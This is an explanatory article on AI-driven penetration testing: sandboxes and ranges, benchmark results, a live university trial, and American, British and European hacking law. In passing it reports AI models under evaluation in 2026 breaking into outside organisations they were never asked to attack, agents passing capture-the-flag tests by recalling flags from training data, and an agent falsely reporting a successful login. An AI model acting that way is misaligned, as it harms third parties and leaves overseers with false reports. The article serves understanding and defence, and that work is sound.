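# Why automated penetration testing is mostly confined to sandboxes and authorised systems

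## What is automated penetration testing, and what is a sandbox?

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system, made with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. Companies and public bodies hire specialist firms to do it or keep testers on their own staff. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the test to a visit to the doctor, who finds high blood pressure before it causes harm. Unlike a blood-pressure check, however, a penetration test can break the system being tested, because the tester uses the same techniques as a criminal.

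Automated penetration testing uses software to do some or all of this work. For years the software carried out single steps that a person had chosen. The newest tools are autonomous offensive agents, programs that choose and carry out their own attack steps towards a goal. Most of them run on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Developers and researchers often confine such tools to a sandbox, an isolated environment built so that nothing inside it can affect outside systems.

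### What a tester does

Larkfield Garden Supplies is an invented online shop. It has a public website, a database behind it that holds customers' names and addresses, and an office network that staff use to pack orders and pay wages. Larkfield rents its servers from a hosting company and passes card payments to a payment firm. The owner hires a penetration tester.

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), the standard American guide, written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts a planning phase before any technical work. In this phase, the two sides set goals and rules, and management signs its approval. The tester then begins reconnaissance, working out which internet addresses belong to Larkfield, which of its machines respond, and what software and version each one runs. Staff names from the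 website may also help, since they hint at login names.

Next the tester looks for a weakness by comparing those version numbers with public databases of known flaws and drawing on experience. Suppose Larkfield's search box passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. A visitor could then type database commands instead of "watering can", and the database would run them. To prove the weakness is real, the tester writes or borrows an exploit, which is code or a sequence of actions that uses a weakness to gain access or control.

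The first break-in rarely gives the tester everything. The tester tries to gain an administrator's powers on the captured web server, then uses it to attack machines that can't be reached directly from the internet, such as the payroll computer. *Attack Planning in the Real World* (Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte, 2013) describes attacking from a captured machine in this way as pivoting. Each captured machine gives a new view of the network, so the tester repeats the cycle, starting with reconnaissance. The test ends with a report that describes each weakness, rates its danger and explains how to repair it.

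A vulnerability scan does less than a penetration test. The scanner sends requests to a machine and infers from the replies that a flaw may be present. It does not try to exploit the flaw, so its findings remain unconfirmed, as the Government of British Columbia's *Vulnerability Assessment and Penetration Testing* explains. A scanner might report that Larkfield runs an old version of its shop software, but it would not establish whether the staff had already blocked the flaw by other means, or whether an intruder could get from the website to the wages computer. A penetration tester finds out by trying to break in, and most tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any one of them would. Breaking in can also cause damage. Scarfone and colleagues rank techniques that confirm a weakness as the riskiest part of a security assessment, and say that skilled testers can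 reduce the risk of damage but never remove it.

### Three generations of tools

Scripted exploit frameworks came first. Metasploit, an open-source project that began in 2003, is the best known, and Core Impact and Immunity Canvas are commercial equivalents. Each is a library of ready-made exploits with a common set of controls. The tester makes every decision, including which exploit to launch and at which target, and the framework handles the technical details. Schwartz and Kurniawati (2019) write in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* that this let testers concentrate on which exploit to launch rather than how to build one.

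By March 2010, the penetration testing tool Core Impact held about 700 exploits, and choosing among them had become difficult. Lucangeli Obes and two colleagues at Core Security, which made the tool, added a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. They described every exploit by its preconditions (the attacker controls a machine that can reach the target, and the target runs a certain version of Windows) and its effect (the attacker now controls the target). The planner chained exploits together, in one case using five exploits and four pivots to reach a machine deep in an example network, and the tool could then carry out such plans against real machines. But the planner needed a description of the network in advance, which an outside attacker would not have. Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, judged that such planning was commercially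 valuable mainly for pointing human staff to dangerous paths, and much less for executing the attacks. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward when it succeeds, and over many attempts learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next action. It can learn without an advance model of what each exploit will do, but it needs a great many attempts. Few owners would allow thousands of failed break-ins on a working network, so researchers train these programs in simulators.

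Language-model agents are the third generation. In PentestGPT, an early system from 2023, the model proposed each step in words, and a person typed the commands and pasted back the results. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) review 81 papers on what followed in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*. Developers connected models directly to scanners, exploit frameworks and the command line. They then divided long tests among several agents, because a single agent's reasoning got worse as its record of the test grew. Since 2025, some have trained models by rewarding outcomes that a computer can verify, such as gaining administrator access, and these agents can find strategies absent from human demonstrations. Language models also cope better than rule-based programs when an attack changes the target, for example by crashing a server. According to *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*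 (2025), a model can disregard outdated information about the network, while older systems need explicit correction.

The generations overlap, since agents launch Metasploit exploits and *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) joins a planner to a language model. But an important difference for confinement is that Core Security's planner could only combine actions from a list its makers had written, while an agent with a command line can issue any command a person could, including ones its developer never thought of.

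### Five places to run the same tool

The risk of an automated test depends at least as much on where the tool runs as on which tool it is. A tool can run in five settings, and Larkfield can appear in all of them.

A simulator has no target machines. Larkfield is a set of entries in a computer's memory for a web server, its operating system, its services, and whether the attacker controls it. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) sets out the usual formal scheme. The state is the true condition of the network, the actions are scans and exploits, and each action returns an observation that shows only part of the state. Transitions define how an action changes the state, and rewards encourage progress and penalise actions that use a lot of resources. In NASimEmu, a training system by Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023), every step carries a small penalty,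 and the agent earns a positive reward only by gaining privileged access to a machine with sensitive data. The researchers ran 256 such networks at once. Simulated attacks can't harm anyone, but their results can mislead researchers. In the NASimEmu simulator, an exploit works whenever the matching service is present, while a real machine may have a patch or an unusual configuration. Researchers call this difference between simulation and real systems the "reality gap".

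Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) announced CyberBattleSim, a highly abstract simulator for training such agents. Security Affairs' *Microsoft is open sourcing CyberBattleSim Enterprise Environment Simulator* quotes the company's reasoning that this abstraction "prohibits direct application to real-world systems" and so guards against misuse.

An isolated cyber range is more realistic. It is a simulated network of machines on which people practise or measure attack and defence. The machines are usually virtual, but they run real operating systems and services, so real exploits work against them. Janisch and colleagues built a small range alongside their simulator, with a router, vulnerable Windows and Linux machines, and an attacking machine that turns the agent's choices into Metasploit commands. Larkfield's engineers could build a replica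 of the shop in a range, fill it with invented customers, and rebuild it if an agent wrecked it. The damage stays contained only while the range has no usable route to the outside. If someone leaves a connection open, the agent could harm strangers who know nothing of the exercise, as happened in 2026 when several AI models under evaluation broke into outside organisations.

The staging copy is the version of the shop on which Larkfield's developers try out changes before customers see them. A crash there loses them an afternoon's work. But the copy may sit with the same hosting company as the live shop, hold real customer records, or contain a working password for the payment firm, so a test can harm customers and suppliers without touching the live site. The copy therefore counts as a sandbox only if engineers have isolated it. Scarfone and colleagues suggest using a non-production system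 for any technique likely to knock a service offline, and replacing personal details with false data. They also warn that such copies usually differ from the original in some way, so a tester may miss flaws that exist only in the live version.

A production system is a live system that real users or a business depend on. When Larkfield's owner permits a test of the live shop, the findings apply to the shop itself, but the test can also damage it. Repeated login attempts may lock customers out of their accounts. An exploit may bring down the website on a spring Saturday, the busiest day of the year for a garden shop, or the agent may copy real home addresses into its logs. Other businesses that share the same rented hardware, and haven't agreed to the test, could also lose service.

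The last case is an attack on someone else's system without permission. The agent might follow a link from Larkfield's checkout and attack the payment firm, or a mistyped address might send it to a dental surgery. This is no longer a penetration test by the definition at the start, though the commands could be identical to those of the permitted test. The surgery's staff have made no backups in preparation and have no number to ring, and their patients' records are exposed. The operator, the person or company that set the agent running, may also face legal consequences, since laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) forbid unauthorised access.

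### Scope, rules of engagement and captured flags

Authorisation is permission to access a system, given by someone with the legal power to give it. Larkfield's owner can authorise access to the shop's own machines but not to the payment firm's. Scarfone and colleagues say that if part of a client's network belongs to a third party, that party must usually consent in writing too.

The scope of a test is the list of systems and techniques that are allowed or forbidden. The NIST guide recommends identifying systems by network address and adding an exclusion list for those too important to risk, such as a payroll database. It also tells testers to check, before they start, that the public addresses on the list belong to the client. Scope is part of the rules of engagement, the written terms of a test, which also cover timing, forbidden actions, contacts and conditions for stopping. Testers can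 act within those terms without asking for permission again.

A human tester who is unsure who owns a machine can stop and call to check. With an agent, the operator has to turn the written scope into technical controls, because a contract does not block network traffic. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Best Practices to Achieve the Benefits of Agentic AI in Pentesting* (2026), a rather promotional guide from an industry body, calls for filters on outgoing traffic that make it impossible for the agent to leave its scope. This standard is demanding, and the guide offers no evidence that products meet it.

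Much of the research on agents avoids the problem by using capture-the-flag exercises, hacking challenges in which the player must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, from a target machine. The flag serves as proof of the break-in, so a computer can score attempts without a human judge, and the score can also be used as the reward in training. However, He and colleagues note that these exercises typically present one target, identified in advance, with no active defences, whereas a real attacker must first find the vulnerable machines and then work against live controls. Because the organisers supply the targets, agents also get little practice in working out whose machine they have reached. The scores can also mislead. A comparison that He and colleagues cite found 71 cases in which agents had retrieved the flag from their training data without solving the challenge, and average success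 fell by 29% once the researchers excluded those cases.

### Isolated and authorised

A tool is isolated when it has no path to outside systems, a technical condition that an engineer can check by examining the network. Authorisation is a legal condition that depends on who owns the machines and what the owners have agreed to, so an engineer can't establish it by inspecting the network.

A test can meet either condition without the other. The permitted attack on Larkfield's live shop is authorised but not isolated. If a former contractor broke into the company's sealed test lab and ran an agent on the replica, that attack would be isolated but not authorised. A test can also stop meeting both conditions in a single step. If Larkfield approves a test inside its range, but the range has an open route to the internet, an agent that takes that route leaves both the range and the scope of the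 approval.

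## How much automated testing still happens only in sandboxes?

Academic researchers still test autonomous offensive agents mostly in sandboxes. However, security companies now sell agents that attack customers' live systems with permission.

### What researchers attack

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier tests of AI attackers and reports a live trial of its own. Earlier researchers had used question-and-answer tests, searches for flaws in snippets of code, capture-the-flag exercises, and tasks in which an agent reproduces a publicly known vulnerability. Some had entered agents in live hacking competitions. According to the paper, nobody had comprehensively evaluated capable agents in a real production environment.

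*AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review, by five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, of 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026. The researchers divide an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to persistence (keeping access after a break-in). Agents can handle separate stages, but they often lose track of passwords, login sessions and network routes when an attack moves from one to the next. At Larkfield, an agent might find a password on the web server, record it against the wrong machine, and keep trying a login that could never work. Agents also accept plausible output as proof that an action succeeded, and they pass their mistakes on to the other agents they work with.

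In one benchmark in the review, the success rate across a whole attack was 31%. Incalmo, a research system for attacking networks of several machines, reached its targets in 37 of 40 environments in its own evaluation, while the strongest rival did so in 3. Persistence has the least evidence, with only five studies.

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, tested 19 models on 300 servers they had built for the study. Each server was a container, a package of software that behaves like a small separate machine, on an isolated network shared only with the attacking agent. They chose 30 documented flaws in open-source software that let an intruder run commands remotely. They put each flaw on ten servers, alongside one or three services with no known weakness, so that the agent had to work out what to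 attack. The agent received the server's address and some standard tools, including Metasploit. It succeeded if it gained a working command line on the target before reaching a limit, such as 40 minutes or 40 steps.

The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, broke into 69.3% of the servers with one extra service and 68.7% of those with three. The weakest, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, broke into 12.0% and 10.7%. Models that scored higher on a general-purpose benchmark tended to break into more servers, with a correlation of 0.89 on the simpler servers and 0.83 on the others. Luo and colleagues gave each model three tries at every server and counted one success as enough, so the rate for a single try was probably lower. The task also ended at the first break-in, before the stage changes at which the agents in the 111 studies tended to fail. However, all 19 models date from 2024 or 2025, and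 newer ones are considerably stronger.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, tests AI agents on whole attacks in simulated networks called ranges. Its earlier ranges generally contained a chain of weaknesses that experts had planted for the agent to find. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route. Its designers worked through the likely threats and reviewed the network's security design, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In the tests reported in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models solved the range in every completed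 run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Those conditions make it hard to say how the model would fare against a real company. But the network had no planted route, so an older objection to range results, that the agent merely follows a path somebody laid for it, doesn't apply here.

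### Why researchers build their own targets

Researchers cannot yet determine a model's attacking ability by examining its internal workings, so they have to measure it by experiment. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviews 18 prototype attack systems and points out that the quality of such measurements depends heavily on the testbed. Sandboxes have advantages for this kind of measurement besides safety.

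One reason to test in a sandbox is that researchers know the target has a flaw. Luo and colleagues put a working flaw on every server, so an agent that found nothing had failed. If an agent finds nothing on Larkfield's live shop, it may have missed a flaw, or there may be none. A built target also makes false claims easy to catch. Luo and colleagues checked whether the agent had a process running that could give commands to the target, instead of relying on the agent's own report.

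Repetition matters even more, because the same model can behave very differently from one run to the next. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) tested four models 100 times each against an unchanging target with three vulnerable services. A Claude model exploited all three in 61 runs and none in 31, so a single run could have made it look excellent or useless. A Gemini model exploited all three in 85 runs and none in 8.

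Estimating a success rate therefore takes many attempts, each from the same starting point. Luo and colleagues deleted and rebuilt both the target and the attacker after every try. Their design called for 17,100 attempted break-ins, with each of 19 models making three tries at each of 300 servers. A working network would not stay the same for long enough, even if its owner agreed to the attempts, because staff install updates, users change passwords, and a responsible owner repairs each flaw after learning of it. The university that hosted the trial by Lin and colleagues had fixed every reported flaw before the results were published, so nobody can now repeat the trial under the same conditions.

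Comparing models fairly also requires a controlled environment. Luo and colleagues gave all 19 models identical instructions, tools and targets, which makes it reasonable to attribute differences in the results to the models. On a live network, one agent may change the machines before the next is tested, or traffic may be heavier during one test than another.

### What a sandbox leaves out

Controlled conditions make these experiments repeatable, but they also remove much of what a real attacker has to deal with. AISI has acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts.

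Leaving defenders out of a test range could distort the picture of progress. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on several kinds of task. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%, and success in simulated network attacks rose from 94% to 100%. Success at evasion, which matters when someone is trying to detect the attack, rose only from 51% to 52%. A range without defenders therefore measures the skills that improved but misses the near lack of progress in evasion.

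Sandboxes also lack real users. If an agent locks an account on a container, no customer loses access and the researcher deletes the container a few minutes later, so researchers have little reason to record the damage. As Markovic explains, the reviewers of the 111 studies want evaluators to track account lockouts, service disruption and security alerts, and to check whether the agent restores every file, permission and scheduled task it has altered. They also want a record of who owns each password an agent finds, and on which machine the agent may use it, before the agent tries it.

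Real networks are also untidier than test servers. Luo and colleagues added harmless services as distractions, but they discarded any combination that would not run together properly. The success rate was only about 7% higher on servers with one extra service than on those with three, so the distractions made little difference. This result is informative about a server with four compatible programs, but much less so about an office network with thousands of machines, some obsolete and some set up by people who have since left.

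Researchers can narrow these gaps by making ranges more realistic, but this may make the ranges less isolated. In one comparison of two ranges, AISI gave the agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. A study can therefore be sandboxed in the everyday sense without meeting the strict definition.

### Agents and professionals on a university network

Lin and colleagues ran tests on a live network to find out what sandbox tests miss. A large research university let them test its computer science networks, which held about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks. Seven of the subnetworks were reachable from the public internet. Most of the machines ran Unix-like systems, and the rest included Windows computers and embedded devices. The researchers recruited ten cybersecurity professionals, paid them $2,000 each, and asked for at least ten hours of work. They also tested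 six existing agents and one of their own, called ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents, up to eight at a time in this trial, and a separate component checks that each reported flaw is relevant and reproducible.

Every finding earned points for how hard it was to detect, how hard it was to exploit, and how serious it was. Severity was worth from 1 point for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. If a participant confirmed a flaw but did not exploit it, the researchers subtracted one-fifth of the exploitation points instead of adding them in full, so exploiting a flaw scored more than only confirming it.

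The stronger version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It used models from several companies and submitted 11 findings, of which 9 were valid. The winning professional submitted 13, all valid. ARTEMIS would still have come second on severity alone, and third on the number of valid findings, so its rank does not depend much on the scoring formula. Another version, which used only OpenAI's GPT-5, beat five of the ten professionals, but only 6 of its 11 findings were valid. Eight of the ten professionals made no false reports.

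Some of the differences came from details that a simplified test range might not include. Eight of the professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool for Windows machines. ARTEMIS could not operate the tool's graphical interface, so it reported some minor faults there and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals managed to breach. The server's encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not load the page, and the professionals gave up, while ARTEMIS set its command-line tool to ignore the problem. In another case, ARTEMIS wrongly reported that default passwords had worked. It took the server's "200 OK" reply as a sign of success, but the server had sent it back to the login page.

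Laboratory results did not predict performance on the university network well. Incalmo, which had reached its targets in 37 of 40 laboratory environments, stalled during early reconnaissance here and found nothing. Lin and colleagues also had scores for three agent set-ups on Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag challenges, and these can be compared with the same set-ups' scores on the university network.

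| Agent and model | Success on Cybench | Score on the live network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

On Cybench, ARTEMIS and the simpler CyAgent scored almost the same when both used GPT-5, but on the live network ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to planning and the ability to keep going, which short challenges on a single machine hardly test. Each agent ran only once, though, so a second run might have changed the order.

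The ARTEMIS version that finished second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 the abstract gives for a professional. The abstract's figure of $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" comes from the version that ran on GPT-5 and finished seventh. The $59 and $18 cover only the fees for using the models, and a member of the research team also watched every agent session, ready to end it.

The team could stop an agent by killing its program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection, and the university's IT staff also watched the network. No agent left the agreed scope. The IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the trial lacked active defenders, though it had a messy network and real users. It was also short, at ten scored hours, whereas most professional tests last one or two weeks.

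### Live testing as a business

Companies began selling autonomous testing before academics measured it on a live network. Lin and colleagues cite the American company XBOW's product as an example of a closed commercial tool. They say such tools appeal to buyers because human testing is expensive and no organisation can keep it going continuously.

XBOW became known through HackerOne, a platform where organisations invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems and often pay for what they find. In June 2025 its agent reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking. The targets were live systems whose owners had published terms for testing. XBOW said it submitted nearly 1,060 reports and that its staff reviewed them first, in line with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. HackerOne produces the ranking, but the account of how the agent worked and how much people helped comes from XBOW.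 The ranking also doesn't show how many flaws the agent missed.

Other security companies have followed. Wiz offers customers a Red Agent that looks for exploitable weaknesses in their systems, and Sophos has tried an agent on its own network. Vendors choose which results to publish and have an obvious interest in reporting successes. Their reports are therefore good evidence of live use, but weak evidence of how well the agents perform or how often something goes wrong. ARTEMIS is still better evidence of performance because Lin and colleagues published the failures too, although its results are a year old and come from one university.

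### Does lack of ability still explain the confinement?

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that fully autonomous attacks were not yet possible. There was good evidence for this at the time. Agents kept failing between stages, and in the best-known successes on live systems, people had supervised the agent or checked its findings.

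That judgement was soon out of date. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April, and by December the Astra models were completing Zero Energy without human help. Both were simulated networks without defenders, so these results alone would not settle whether models could break into real ones. But in 2026 several models under evaluation also broke into outside organisations that nobody had asked them to attack.

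Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that level. It has since rated both Astra models Critical, and AISI thinks its own Zero Energy results support the rating. Irregular's and AISI's findings may differ because they tested different targets, and "hardened" covers a wide range of defences.

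Lack of ability therefore poorly explains why some uses remain confined. Training by trial and error stays in simulators and ranges because it takes thousands of failed attacks. Comparisons between models stay there because they need identical targets and known answers. A stronger model would not change either need. In 2025, ARTEMIS was tested on a live network with the university's agreement and someone monitoring it, even though its models were far less capable than Astra.

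An agent's ability still affects how people use it on live systems. People have to check the findings of an agent that mistakes a login page for a successful break-in, and supervise one that loses track of which password belongs to which machine. With the strongest models, high ability has begun to be a reason for confinement. AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards switched off, and evaluators have more reason than before to keep a model away from other people's machines if it can get through a well-secured network in an afternoon.

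## When is it legal to break into a computer system?

Breaking into a computer system is legal when someone with the authority to permit it has given permission. The university that hosted the 2025 trial had agreed to the attacks on its network, so the researchers were providing it with a service. Sending the same commands without permission would have been a crime, even if the researchers had intended to report every flaw.

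The main American, British and European hacking laws all work this way, and none has a separate rule for attacks that software selects. Anyone who runs an agent against a network therefore needs at least the same permission as someone attacking it manually. The laws differ on what an attacker must know to be guilty, how far permission extends, and whether making the tool can itself be a crime.

### The American offence

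The basic American offence is in paragraph (a)(2) of the CFAA, which GovInfo officially publishes as *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*. It applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information from a "protected computer".

Congress did not define "access" in the Act. A stranger who types database commands into the search box on Larkfield's website and gets back the customer list has clearly accessed the database. It is harder to say whether a scan that only shows which of Larkfield's machines respond counts as access. But the Act also covers attempts, so a scan made in preparation for a break-in could be legally risky even if the break-in fails.

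Congress also left "authorization" undefined, although authorization is what separates a penetration tester from a criminal. Whether the database attack is lawful depends on the owner's permission, not on the tester's skill, employer or motive.

The offence requires intent. Under *9-48.000*, the section of the US Department of Justice's manual that covers CFAA charges, federal prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A tester who mistypes an address and enters a dental surgery's network has probably committed no crime, but continuing after the surgery phones them probably is one. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how the intent requirement applies when an agent picks its own target.

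The two remaining elements rarely help a defendant. The basic offence covers any information, whatever its value. A "protected computer" includes any machine used in or affecting commerce between states or with other countries, even one outside the United States. Almost every computer connected to the internet qualifies.

A first offence carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private gain, acted to further another crime or civil wrong, or took information worth more than $5,000. Paid testers work for commercial advantage almost by definition, so a testing firm that knowingly attacked the wrong company could face the higher maximum.

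Paragraph (a)(5) deals with damage, which the Act defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. The first of its three offences is sending a program or command and intentionally causing damage without authorisation. This can apply to someone who never gets in, such as an attacker who floods a website until it fails. The other two punish damage that results from intentional unauthorised access. One requires recklessness about the damage, while the other requires only that damage and loss followed, whatever the intruder's state of mind about the damage. An intruder who accidentally crashes Larkfield's server can therefore be guilty of a damage offence, but a permitted tester who does the same generally can't, because the access was authorised and the damage was unintended.

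### Van Buren and the limits of permission

Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, took a bribe to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The lower courts upheld his conviction for exceeding authorised access. In June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed their decision by six votes to three. Mann explains the ruling in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*.

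The case depended on the meaning of "so" in the Act's definition of exceeding authorised access, which covers people who use their permitted access to a computer to get information that they are "not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to cover the circumstances of the search, including its purpose. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, took it to refer to the only method the definition had already mentioned, using a computer one has permission to access. Since Van Buren could lawfully get licence-plate records through the computer he used, his corrupt purpose did not matter under the Act.

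Barrett called the resulting test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a system, and the same applies to each area within it. Barrett also thought the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people who break computer-use policies in trivial ways, such as using a false name on Facebook.

This decision doesn't help an outsider who attacks Larkfield without permission, since every gate is down. It matters more for an authorised tester who breaks the rules. Suppose Larkfield's owner allows an agent to attack the web server on Sunday nights, forbids it to guess passwords, and puts the payroll database off limits. If the agent guesses passwords on a Tuesday, the operator has broken the contract. But the gate to the web server was up, so the operator has a good argument that nobody exceeded authorised access. That argument doesn't cover the payroll database,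 which the agent had no right to enter on any day.

The Court did not decide whether a gate must be technical, such as a password, or whether a written rule is enough. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* adds that the Court did not explain how a wrongdoer must get around the gate. These open questions cause more difficulty for penetration testers than for employees, because a tester's job is to get past technical barriers, and often only the written scope shows which ones the tester may pass.

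The Justice Department has partly filled the gap for criminal cases. Prosecutors will generally charge someone with exceeding authorised access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas. A contract counts only if it bans access to particular files, databases or accounts in all circumstances. The outright ban on the payroll database would probably qualify, but the Sunday rule would not. The department also won't argue that breaking a condition automatically ends someone's permission. It does treat permission as ended once the owner clearly withdraws it and the defendant has received and understood the message. Someone must therefore be able to stop the agent if Larkfield's owner writes to call off the test.

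### Britain, the European Union and Germany

Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* can apply earlier in an attack. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The attacker need not obtain anything or even get in. The intent need not be directed at any particular computer or data, so the offence can cover someone who releases an agent to look for whatever it can find, provided that person knows the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years.

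Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, and carries up to ten years in prison. The person must know that the act is unauthorised and must either intend the impairment or be reckless about it. "Doing an act" includes causing an act to be done, so an attacker who has a program send the commands can still be liable. Permission to access a computer doesn't necessarily authorise acts that impair it. If Larkfield forbids anything likely to take its website offline, a tester who knowingly floods the server may commit this offence during an otherwise permitted test.

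A more serious offence, in section 3ZA, applies to unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. Recklessness is enough here too, and the maximum sentence is 14 years, or life in the worst cases. In July 2026 a London court sentenced two young men to five and a half years each under this section for an attack on the city's transport authority. This was only the second conviction under the section, according to *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026).

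In Britain, it is unclear how far a customer's permission covers an agent's own choices. Under section 17(5) of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the person needs consent to access "of the kind in question" from somebody entitled to control it. The barrister Richard Hanstock points out that Parliament wrote these provisions for human decision-makers, and that no reported British case settles whether a customer's consent covers targets and techniques the agent selected for itself. The argument for consent is strong if the customer named the machines and techniques, but a vague instruction to "test our security" leaves much more room for dispute.

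In the European Union, Directive 2013/40/EU on attacks against information systems sets a minimum standard for national laws. Under Article 3, member states must punish intentional access "without right" to all or part of an information system, at least where the attacker gets past a security measure and the case isn't minor. Article 2 defines "without right" as conduct that the owner or another right holder has not authorised, or that national law does not permit. The preamble cites someone a company has assigned to test its security as an example of a person acting without criminal intent. Articles 4 and 5 cover interference with systems and data.

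Germany's main access offence, section 202a of its criminal code, applies to anyone who, without authority, overcomes a protection to reach data not meant for them. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. German courts have accepted weak protection as enough, so this requirement may not protect researchers who stumble on badly secured data. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a freelance programmer €3,000 for entering a database with a password that its owner had left readable in software. The programmer had reported the flaw. An appeal court upheld the conviction later that year.

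### Who can consent

The German programmer had a customer's permission to investigate a fault. The customer used software from Modern Solution that connected to the company's own database, which held records belonging to many other shops and their buyers. The customer could let the programmer examine its copy of the software, but could not authorise access to Modern Solution's database.

Larkfield's owner has the same problem with the payment firm and with others. The hosting company controls the physical servers and the software that divides each one among several customers. A web address ending in Larkfield's name may lead to a machine run by a delivery company. The owner also can't consent on behalf of another business that shares a server with Larkfield, or for an employee's private email account that is open on an office computer.

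A test of a rented server therefore needs permission from both the customer and the host. The large cloud companies give theirs in advance through published policies. Amazon Web Services lets customers test listed services in their own accounts without asking first, but forbids denial-of-service attacks and floods of requests. Microsoft has not required advance notice since 2017. Its Azure rules forbid automated testing that generates large amounts of traffic and any testing of other customers' assets. Google Cloud requires no notice either, as long as the tests affect only the customer's own projects.

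These policies make it fairly easy to test a rented server legally, but they depend on a boundary that an agent may be able to cross. Suppose an agent takes over Larkfield's website and then finds a flaw in the host's software that lets it read the memory of another customer on the same server. An agent rewarded for gaining access may treat this as a success, as a human attacker would. But neither permission applies, because Larkfield never had the power to allow this attack and the host expressly refused to allow it.

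A mistake about ownership carries less legal risk than deliberate trespass. The Justice Department's policy and section 1 of the British Act both require knowledge, so a tester who was misled by a client about who owned a server would have a good answer to a criminal charge in either country, although the server's owner would still have suffered the attack.

Permission must also cover whoever carries out the attack. If Larkfield hires a testing firm and the firm uses an agent run by another company, the firm may have no right to pass on Larkfield's permission. Hanstock reports that some contracts now say permission covers autonomous activity, but no court has tested that wording.

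### The courthouse in Iowa

A test of a building's security shows what can happen when two public bodies disagree over consent. The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security company Coalfire to test its computer systems and some of its buildings. Early on 11 September 2019, two Coalfire employees, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, set off an alarm inside the Dallas County courthouse.

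De Mercurio and Wynn give their own account in *Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026). They found a door unlocked, closed it, and then bypassed it to document the weakness. They waited for the police, and six officers checked their identities and authorisation and told them they were free to go. Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and had them taken to jail. Security Today's *Men Arrested For Breaking Into Iowa Courthouse* (2019) quotes an email in which Leonard wrote that the building "belonged to the taxpayers of Dallas County" and that the state had no authority to permit a break-in there.

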